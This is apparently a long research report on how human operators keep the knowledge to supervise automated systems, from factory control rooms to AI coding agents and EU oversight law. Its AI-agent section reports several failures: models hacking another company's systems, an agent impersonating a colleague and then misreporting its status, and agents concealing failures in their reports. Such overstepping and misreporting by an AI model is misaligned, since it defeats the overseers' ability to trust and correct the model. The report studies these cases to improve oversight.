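Even the practice group lost some skill. When students had to run two procedures at once, the average output of those who had practiced fell from 435 liters of purified gas at the end of training to 294 liters at the final test. Without a refresher, average output fell from 490 liters to 44. In the experiment where later steps depended on a temperature, the rehearsal group's output fell from 351 liters to less than one. These losses occurred over two or three weeks among novices, so they don't show how often an experienced operator needs a refresher.

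These refreshers renewed skill and knowledge of the steps, but the researchers did not test structural knowledge. A student can memorize that a tank must fill before the heater starts without knowing why. To renew structural knowledge, the factory's trainer could ask operators to draw the seven arrows from memory, or to explain which systems would stop after a power failure and in what order. No refresher can renew state knowledge for long, because the readings will have changed by the next shift.

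The same refresher may also suit some operators better than others. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), where Frank and Kluge did their research, reports that people with greater cognitive ability, motivation and experience are more likely to keep their skills and apply them to new situations. Feedback and tools that direct learners' attention to relevant information also help during initial training.

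### Training for judgment

The Patriot is a US air defense system that can select and attack targets automatically while its crew monitors it. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units fired on friendly forces they had misclassified. Official boards of inquiry concluded that crew training had contributed, and criticized practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment".

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, explain that crews need to know the facts and rules, decide what to do in a particular situation, and operate the controls. Instructors taught the facts in a classroom and the controls in a simulator, but crews got little practice in using the facts to decide what to do. The training therefore taught them to respond to one signal with one action. Hawley and colleagues consider such training suitable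 for setting up equipment but not for managing an air battle.

The factory's operator could have the same problem. A drill might teach the operator to start the reserve pump when both lines stop. That helps if the main pump has failed, but not if a closed valve is blocking the pipe to the lines. To exercise structural knowledge as well as skill, a trainer could present the same two alarms with a different cause each time, and ask for a diagnosis and a prediction before allowing any action.

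Hawley and colleagues recommend that their crews use deliberate practice, in which people work to improve under a teacher or coach. It requires realistic scenarios, a review with feedback after each exercise, and enough time to develop expertise. They also cite research showing that highly skilled people need less effort to maintain situation awareness and recover it faster after an interruption. Practice may therefore help with state knowledge indirectly. A returning operator still has to find out that the reserve pump is running, but can learn through practice to check the pump first.

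Hawley and colleagues base their advice on earlier research and their own observations of training. They did not test whether crews trained this way make fewer mistakes. They also acknowledge that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even if designers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it occurs. A simulator can include only the dependencies that its builders know about, so an operator could pass every exercise and still have the same wrong dependency in their mental model as the simulator has.

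### Ten minutes of manual control

Operators can also practice on the real system by taking over from the automation for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants monitored an automated engine display while they tracked a target and managed fuel. One group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, participants took over only if they had been monitoring poorly. A control group left the task to the automation throughout.

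For the first 40 minutes, all groups missed most of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the automation ran the task again for the remaining 40 minutes. During that time, both groups that had the opportunity to take over detected significantly more failures than before. The experiment did not measure the benefit beyond that period.

The method's practicality depends on how long the benefit lasts. If it lasts only 40 minutes, an operator would have to take over nine or ten times in an eight-hour shift, whereas one session a month would be enough if it lasts a month. It is also unclear why participants improved. They may have learned what normal readings look like, started to doubt the automation, or become more alert after a change of activity.

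Better detection of failures means better state knowledge. Manual control also gives operators practice, and it might renew their structural knowledge if the systems are linked, because intervening can teach people more than watching. For example, an operator who reduces the cooling by hand can see the temperature rise on both lines, which confirms both causal links. The experiment did not test this kind of learning.

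Scheduled manual control seems more suitable for rare failures than performance-based manual control. The performance-based version can detect poor monitoring only when an operator misses a failure, and the factory might have no failures for months. A schedule doesn't need any failures, but each session carries some risk. If the operator reduces the cooling too far, both lines overheat, so sessions should take place when production is low and an automatic limit can prevent serious damage.

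Adaptive automation generalizes this idea by moving tasks between people and machines as conditions change. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These averages don't show that operators understood the dependencies better, and an operator with less work does not necessarily get more practice.

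### Causing a failure on purpose

Some software companies deliberately cause small failures in running systems, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Teams also stage practice incidents, where they find and repair a prepared fault. Both methods let people experience failures without waiting for an accident, but only a test on the real system can reveal a dependency that nobody had recorded.

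Suppose the factory's operators believe that line B doesn't need the network because it keeps its settings in its own controller. They can test this in four steps:

1. They write down a prediction: if the network stops for five minutes, line B will continue unchanged.
2. They choose a morning when line A is already stopped for cleaning, since they expect it to lose its settings. A technician stands beside line B, and everyone agrees to reconnect the network at the first sign of trouble.
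3. They disconnect the network itself and leave the power supply on. Cutting the power would also stop the cooling, and they couldn't tell which of the two had affected line B.
4. They compare what happened with the prediction and correct the diagram if necessary.

If line B stops a few seconds after the network does and recovers when the network returns, the operators have probably found a missing arrow. If nothing happens, they can be more confident that there is no arrow, but not certain, because line B might check the network for new settings only once an hour.

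We can calculate how much the test should change their minds. Suppose they start out 90 percent sure that line B is independent of the network, and a five-minute test would reveal 80 percent of possible dependencies. If line B keeps running, the probability that it depends on the network after all is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.02.

They should now be about 98 percent sure. A longer test could make them more certain, but it would also do more harm if they were wrong.

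Tests also give operators more to learn from than the 0.6 breakdowns a year that each sees. Testing each of the factory's six systems twice a year would add twelve events, or 2.4 per operator. Operators would have to take turns so that the same person doesn't always see the network fail.

Engineers who use chaos engineering report that it exposes hidden dependencies and backups that don't work. Such reports can show that a test found a particular fault, but not that the engineers' mental models became more accurate overall, since a company may publicize its successes and say little about tests that taught nobody anything. To measure the effect on what engineers know, researchers would have to compare teams that run these tests with teams that don't, and ask the engineers to draw or predict the dependencies before and after.

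Live tests also carry more risk in a factory than in a group of interchangeable servers. If one test in a hundred causes a ten-hour stoppage, twelve tests a year will stop production for an average of 1.2 hours, in addition to the planned interruptions. The tests may be worth that loss in a packaging plant. A chemical plant can't switch off a reactor's cooling as a test, so its operators have to rely on simulators and planned maintenance.

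People also have to think of a fault before they can rehearse it. Random selection helps somewhat, but Chaos Monkey randomizes only which server it shuts down, not the kind of failure. Testing one system at a time misses failures that occur only in combination. Six systems have fifteen possible pairs, and the number of tests grows quickly if they must also cover conditions such as a flat battery in the reserve pump.

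### What a team can know together

Most control rooms have several operators, and one may know what another has forgotten. Suppose three operators are each as accurate as the one who found five of the seven real arrows and drew three false ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given real arrow is (2/7)³, or about 2 percent.

Simply adding their knowledge together would also collect their mistakes. At least one of them would draw each absent arrow with a probability of 1 − (20/23)³, or 34 percent, so the combined diagram would contain about eight false arrows. They would do better to keep only arrows that at least two of them drew:

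| | One operator | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| d′ | 1.7 | 2.5 |

A team can therefore have a more accurate model than any of its members. But the calculation assumes that their errors are independent, and operators who learned from the same outdated diagram will tend to make the same errors, so a vote among them will confirm the diagram. When team members disagree, testing or inspecting the equipment is more reliable than voting.

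Knowledge can also be spread across a team without being available when it is needed. Suppose one operator knows that the network needs the power supply and another knows that line A needs the network. Together they can predict that a power failure will stop line A, but only if they talk in the minute before it stops. They also have to know whom to ask, and researchers call this knowledge transactive memory. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators collectively had several of the necessary clues but rarely shared them.

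The STELLA report (2017), which came out of a workshop on software outages, describes engineers who each had a partial and partly outdated model of their system. Incidents exposed the gaps. To understand an outage, the engineers had to combine what they knew and correct it as they went. The report is based on engineers' accounts of particular incidents, which were probably more surprising than everyday faults, so it doesn't show how inaccurate engineers' models usually are.

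Teams lose skill too, but researchers have studied this much less. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, found 67 papers since 2012 on individual skill loss and three on team skill loss. They trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, to respond to a simulated explosion on an oil rig. In team missions, one student directed the rig workers, one the helicopters and one the boats. In individual missions, each student directed all three groups. The students trained for five hours over two days and returned after an average of 73 days.

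On their return, some students started with an individual mission and others with a team mission. Teams' performance declined less if their members had first worked alone. The difference was fairly large (0.71 standard deviations), even though a mission lasted at most ten minutes. These teams had completed an extra mission before their team test, so any kind of practice might have helped. But students who started with a team mission did not benefit similarly when they later worked alone.

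Arthur and colleagues point out that students who worked alone got to perform every part of the task. This suggests that the factory's operators should sometimes practice each other's jobs. A cooling specialist who always takes that role in team exercises may never have to think about what the network does to line A. The students had no job experience, so the advantage may be smaller for operators who have worked in several roles.

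Individual practice is not enough for a team, however. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies in which three-person drone crews lost some of their coordination within ten weeks but soon regained it. Differences in how the members interacted explained more of the loss in team performance than differences in individual competence did. Hawley and colleagues warn that crew members need to interact less often under automation, so their coordination may have faded by the time a failure requires it.

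A crew that regains its skills quickly may still be too slow. Arthur and colleagues suggest that people seem to forget less of a complex task partly because a long test gives them time to relearn it during the test. The factory's power failure reaches every system within nine minutes, so a crew that needs ten minutes to get used to working together again will be too late.

### Handovers and incident reviews

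A handover between shifts mainly renews state knowledge. The departing operator can say that the cooling has been on the reserve pump since the morning, that the main pump will be back at four, and that line B can't take extra load before then. The incoming operator could read the pump's status on a display, but probably not the plan or the limit. Having the incoming operator explain what would happen if the reserve pump failed also exercises structural knowledge and shows whether they understood the message.

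Handovers can pass on errors as well. If one shift wrongly believes line B doesn't need the network, the next shift will hear it from a trusted colleague and have little reason to check. A list of recent equipment changes, written by the engineers who made them, would give operators a source that doesn't depend on what the previous shift believed.

Incident reviews can correct structural knowledge, because a real failure has just tested it. Reviewers need to record what each operator expected at the time and compare it with what happened. If they record only that a fuse failed, the factory will replace the fuse, but nobody will learn that two operators had expected the network to stay up. Reviewers should also interview operators soon after the incident, because a dependency seems obvious once everyone knows about it, and operators may forget that it surprised them.

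When all five operators discuss the review of each breakdown, they can all learn from it, including those who were off duty. The off-duty operators miss the experience of diagnosing the fault under pressure, but a trainer can give them the same alarms in the simulator before telling them the cause. Someone also has to correct the diagram and the simulator, or in the next drill operators will practise with a mental model that the incident showed to be wrong.

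## Does the problem also arise with AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, change files and send messages. A person gives it a goal, and it works towards that goal over many steps, choosing each step itself. Suppose the factory's engineer wants line B to take its settings from the network, as line A already does, and divides the work among four agents. One writes the program that chooses the settings, one adapts line B's controller, one writes tests, and one updates the control room display. The engineer now supervises four automated systems. Hours may pass without trouble before a test fails, and the fault could then be in the program, the controller or the test itself.

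Some organizations run far more than four agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about one every two minutes.

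People review very few of the agents' records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a separate system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The reviewers look at the cases the software sends them, so they depend on it to recognize trouble, much as Waymo's assistants depend on a vehicle to request help. Other staff have to check what the agents produce, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

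### Dependencies that appear during the work

The factory's seven dependencies exist before the shift begins and stay the same until engineers change the equipment. The four agents might start with none, each working in its own folder. An hour later, the testing agent may have copied its expected values from a file that the settings agent is still editing, and the display agent may be using names that the controller agent invented. Nobody planned these two dependencies, and both may be gone by the next day.

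*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* traces this difference to the interfaces. Engineers specify the interface between two conventional components in advance and can test it. The interface between two agents consists of what one agent writes and how the other interprets it. An agent may also start using new tools or pass work to additional agents after testing. Structural knowledge, which can stay accurate for years in the factory, may therefore go out of date almost as fast as state knowledge.

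Forbidding these links would often defeat the purpose of using several agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine agents worked on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. They recovered 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. Nine agents can have 72 one-way links between them, but a link is real only if one agent used another's message.

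Some faults appear only when the agents' work is combined. In one of the military scenarios in *Testing and Evaluation*, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the three may be based on different positions and timetables for the same forces. An operator who checks the plans one at a time will find nothing wrong. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts while coordinating their plans, but in the scenario another agent does the coordinating.

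Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, which makes the model a common cause of failure. Suppose three agents check a program and each misses 10 percent of faults. Together they miss one fault in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same faults, in which case the second and third checks add nothing. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but an operator who sees three approvals can't tell where. Shared memory creates a similar risk, because one wrong entry can change the behavior of every agent that uses it.

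An agent's work can also affect systems that nobody assigned to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). An operator who considers only the dependencies among the assigned systems would overlook such effects.

Agents can change even when nobody changes the dependencies. A company may replace the underlying model overnight. An agent that remembers earlier work can also respond differently to the same request a week later, even if nobody has updated it. Line B's new cooling unit left a record that engineers could pass on to the operators, but a gradual change in an agent's memory may leave no record that anyone would think to read.

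### How an error spreads unnoticed

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced how errors developed in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a median gap of another 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence.

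Most of the 95 errors began in a single agent's plans or information about the task. Only 11 began in the messages, shared memory or handovers between agents. An operator who watches only those channels would therefore miss most errors when they begin, although the errors can later spread through them.

An agent that has failed can look normal to its operator. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A status display would have shown an agent waiting for a colleague, as an operator would expect.

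A finished answer can be just as misleading. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Similarly, the flat lines on FirstEnergy's paper charts continued after the data had stopped.

Intervening can also be harder with an AI agent than restarting a pump. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. In those cases, the operator has to know more than that the run has failed, because they must find and correct the faulty plan or rule.

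Claude, an AI model, read and classified the runs, so some of the classifications may be wrong. The sample also contains only failed runs. Successful runs may contain plenty of contradictory evidence too, so an operator who stopped an agent at every contradiction might interrupt a lot of good work.

### Agents can answer questions

Operators of AI agents have an advantage over pump operators because they can ask the system what it is doing. The engineer could ask the testing agent where its expected values came from and discover a dependency in seconds. An agent can also summarize a morning's work for someone who has just returned, or stop and ask for help.

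Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting.

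These questions give the operator small, regular updates, which a quiet factory doesn't. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. An agent's answers may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The engineer should therefore open the file to confirm the testing agent's answer.

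### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic compared people who had used it for different numbers of sessions:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

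A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that users change strategy as they gain experience, from checking every step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users' higher rate of interruptions may mean that they monitor actively and have learned when they need to step in. If so, they resemble the British railway signallers who let the automation run because they could predict what it would do.

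The same figures are also consistent with users understanding less of what the agent does. A user who approves each action has to look at it, however briefly, and so has some idea of what the agent has done. With automatic approval, the user may notice only the faults that show on the screen, and so could interrupt more often yet miss more faults. *Testing and Evaluation* points out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, so a high rate doesn't show which has happened.

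Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the way Anthropic counts them. Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong file. A new user prevents this by refusing permission. An experienced user with automatic approval sees the same mistake coming and stops the agent, and only this second correction counts as an interruption. To compare how often the two users intervene, we would need to count refusals too.

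Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32 percent of interruptions, they gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. And people who are still using the product after 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

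Above all, the data do not include the faults that users missed. Usage records alone can't distinguish a user who understands the agent from one who only feels comfortable with it. A researcher could tell the two apart by checking a sample of finished work for faults and asking the users to explain what the agent had changed.

These users intervene often. They interrupt 9 percent of turns, or about one in eleven, and eleven turns of the median length (45 seconds) take about eight minutes. In the factory, years may pass between power failures. But some work with agents is moving toward longer gaps between interventions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before shortening somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate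 on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic's customers also involve people less in complex work, with some human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so operators may know least about the most complex work, which is also the hardest to check.

### Checking without finding the fault

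*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants worked on six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden fault but passed the check. The instructions warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

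Participants readily noticed the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, for example, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the hidden fault ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers followed each attempt to see how far it got:

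| What the participant did | Tasks with a hidden fault (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check. The largest drop is between checking something and checking a specific risk, so most people did look, but many didn't know what to look for. Telling them to be more careful might not help, because they needed to know how the program could go wrong, just as the factory's operator needs to know which systems a power failure can affect.

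Skill in Python seemed to help programmers fix the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing the work may therefore matter more than being used to the automation, which would fit Andersson's account of control room operators who had started out working among the pumps and valves.

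A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single success afterwards could be enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after one with a visible fault, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

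Faults were also much more frequent than in most supervisory work, since four of the six tasks had one. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28 to 51 percent. An operator whose agents seldom fail gets neither the practice nor the feedback, so operators may do worse in ordinary work than these participants did.

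### Waiting for an agent to finish

An operator also has to decide what to do while an agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. The participants found it hard to predict how long a wait would last. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this felt like a waste of time, and many could not follow the record of its reasoning. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media. Those who switched to other work had to keep track of both that work and the agent, which might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment.

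Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. It lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions about the work, but it can't change the work. In an experiment, 16 people made short videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. The researchers recorded 119 waits, typically a little over a minute long.

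| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of fragmented attention (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Median rating of involvement in the agent's work (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Median rating of mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted choices while the agent was still working. One noticed what kind of game the agent was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, that participant didn't understand this until they saw the finished screen. Sidecar therefore improved state knowledge early enough to be useful.

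However, many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main window. Similarly, licensed nuclear operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant itself when separate displays showed the automation's activity. Pu and colleagues measured attention and asked participants how involved they felt, but did not test whether they could correctly describe what the agent had done. Five participants also said Sidecar's novelty had contributed to their interest, which may fade over months of use.

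### One person, several agents

Participants in both experiments worked with one main agent at a time, so neither experiment shows how well a person supervises several agents that depend on one another. Four of Pu and colleagues' participants said they run several agents at once in their own work, and one described "skipping between conversations". Two sometimes give the same task to several agents, which work independently, and compare the results. The factory's engineer has a harder job because a change in one agent's work can make another's wrong.

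*Testing and Evaluation* predicts that performance will decline when one operator has to monitor many agents under time pressure. The prediction is based partly on studies of remote operation, including Bogg and Birrell's experiment with simulated vehicles. Their findings on how dividing attention hurts performance probably apply to agents too. The studies are less useful for understanding how operators follow dependencies between agents, because one vehicle's next action doesn't normally build on another's unfinished work.

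Careful checking also limits how many agents one operator can supervise. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. By the simple fan-out formula, an operator whose agents each run for 30 minutes could handle seven with five-minute checks but only four with ten-minute checks. An operator who takes on seven may keep up only by checking less thoroughly, and nothing on the screen will show this until a fault causes trouble.

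### Learning with an AI assistant

People who work with AI may never acquire the knowledge they need to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and correcting errors, which is what an operator has to do when an agent fails.

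Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

The participants used an assistant that answered their requests, not an agent that worked by itself for long periods. An agent would leave them even less of the work, so the effect might be larger. Because the quiz came straight after the task, it shows only that people learned less in one session. It doesn't show whether experienced developers forget what they know after months of supervising agents.

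### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does. They extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers can't test everything an agent might do, and reviewing only the finished result misses some errors, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it works. This requires attention, judgment and knowledge of the task, all of which people practice less when an agent does the work. Supervisors also have to approve so many steps that they stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

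Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that did not arise with pumps and autopilots. Developers may use people's approval to train the next version of an agent. If tired operators approve plans because the plans are fluent and easy to skim, training will favor such plans, including some that hide a problem. Faults would then become harder for operators to notice with each version, even if no developer intended this.

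To counteract these effects, the paper recommends a combination of measures for developers and employers. Operators could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related changes together instead of approving each step, and regularly do the task without AI. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate jobs, and make sure that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it. The paper takes some of these ideas from other research and adds some of its own, but does not test them on people who supervise agents.

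One proposal for dealing with rare faults is for employers to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the operator catches them. If an operator reviews 50 pieces of work a week and one in 500 contains a serious fault, the operator will see a real fault about once every ten weeks. Planting one error a week would provide ten times as much practice, and the operator could learn the result the same day. But somebody has to remove every planted error that the operator misses, and employers could misuse the scores to judge staff.

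One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents change too quickly for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support to each side. Participants improved after seeing which of their solutions had failed, so people can adapt. But in ordinary work, a fault may stay hidden, and the operator then learns nothing from it. Participants with more experience of agents did neither better than others, which would have suggested that they had adapted, nor worse, which would have suggested that using agents had weakened their judgment. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

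Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations take attention to read, can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Sidecar illustrates the demand on attention, since its users felt more involved but also found the work more demanding. A tool also can't help much if the operator is exhausted after hours of approvals or doesn't understand the subject.

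Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining objection, that supervision will become unnecessary as developers succeed in making agents do what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that people want different and sometimes conflicting things from the same system. Even an agent that reliably pursued the right goal would need the right information. Anthropic's users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which required them to know something about the work that the agent did not.

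## What do oversight laws require, and can an operator meet the requirement?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively and step in when something goes wrong. These include systems that screen job applicants or protect an electricity supply. The Act's articles on oversight do not limit how many systems one person may supervise, and they do not require anyone to test whether that person can do the job. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

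The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

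The provider must also enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the program that chooses line A's settings were a high-risk AI system:

| Clause | What the operator must be able to do | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Know that the program can't handle a new raw material, and notice strange settings |
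| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Remember that a hundred good settings don't guarantee the next one |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "speed 80" means percent or packs per minute |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Enter the settings by hand |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the program without making line A jam |

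Clause (b) probably achieves the least, because people who know about automation bias can still check too seldom, as even experts do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the law singles out one psychological problem among many. An exhausted or unmotivated operator may also miss a fault.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. But they remain free to organize their own staff, so the factory decides how many systems each operator supervises.

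### One person, several linked systems

Neither article mentions a person who supervises several systems, or systems that depend on one another. The only number in Article 14 is how many people must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as a face in a crowd matched to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for police, border, migration or asylum work.

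Each of the five clauses refers to a single system. An operator could study excellent manuals from all six providers without learning any of the seven connections between the factory's systems. The providers may not know these connections either, because the factory decides how to connect the systems.

Sterz and colleagues note that the list in Article 14 covers a system's output but not its input. When systems are linked, one system's output is often another's input, so an operator who doesn't know where the input comes from is unaware of a dependency between them. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data they control are relevant and representative, but this concerns the quality of the data. An operator could have perfect data without knowing that line A gets them from the network.

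The clause about stopping has a similar gap. The cooling system can halt in a state that is safe for itself, with its pumps off and valves closed, but line B will overheat six minutes later.

A court could still interpret the law as covering dependencies between systems. An operator who doesn't know that line B needs cooling can hardly oversee the cooling "effectively", and the "context of use" could include the systems connected to it. Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to have to define effectiveness, because compliance with technical standards will create only a presumption that a system meets the law. Those standards are late, but Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

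### Later dates and a separate route for machinery

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the deployer's duties.

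Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For years, one operator may therefore supervise a mix of systems, only some of which were built to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

Article 14 does not apply directly to the factory's machines, because the European Union moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled production line will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act will not require the factory that uses the line to assign a competent person to oversee it. Workplace safety laws may still require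 one.

Even then, the rules cover only AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or its failure endangers people or property. Software that only improves performance has no safety function, but the settings program would still count as a safety component if wrong settings could make line A throw out hot packaging, because that would endanger people. Whoever classifies the program needs structural knowledge to work out what its failure can affect.

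### Remote supervisors in Germany and the United States

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor who can deactivate it remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a maneuver and send the data the supervisor needs to evaluate it. The proposal must arrive early enough for the supervisor to decide, and the vehicle must not carry out an approved maneuver that would endanger people. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have certain qualifications, including technical training and a driver's license.

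The German rules don't require the supervisor to watch continuously, so they describe an operator who works on request. The main difficulty for such an operator is out-of-date knowledge of the vehicle's state. The rules address this more directly than Article 14 does, because they require the vehicle to give the supervisor both information and time. But they don't set a number of vehicles per supervisor, and the time that is enough for one request may be too short when 40 arrive together.

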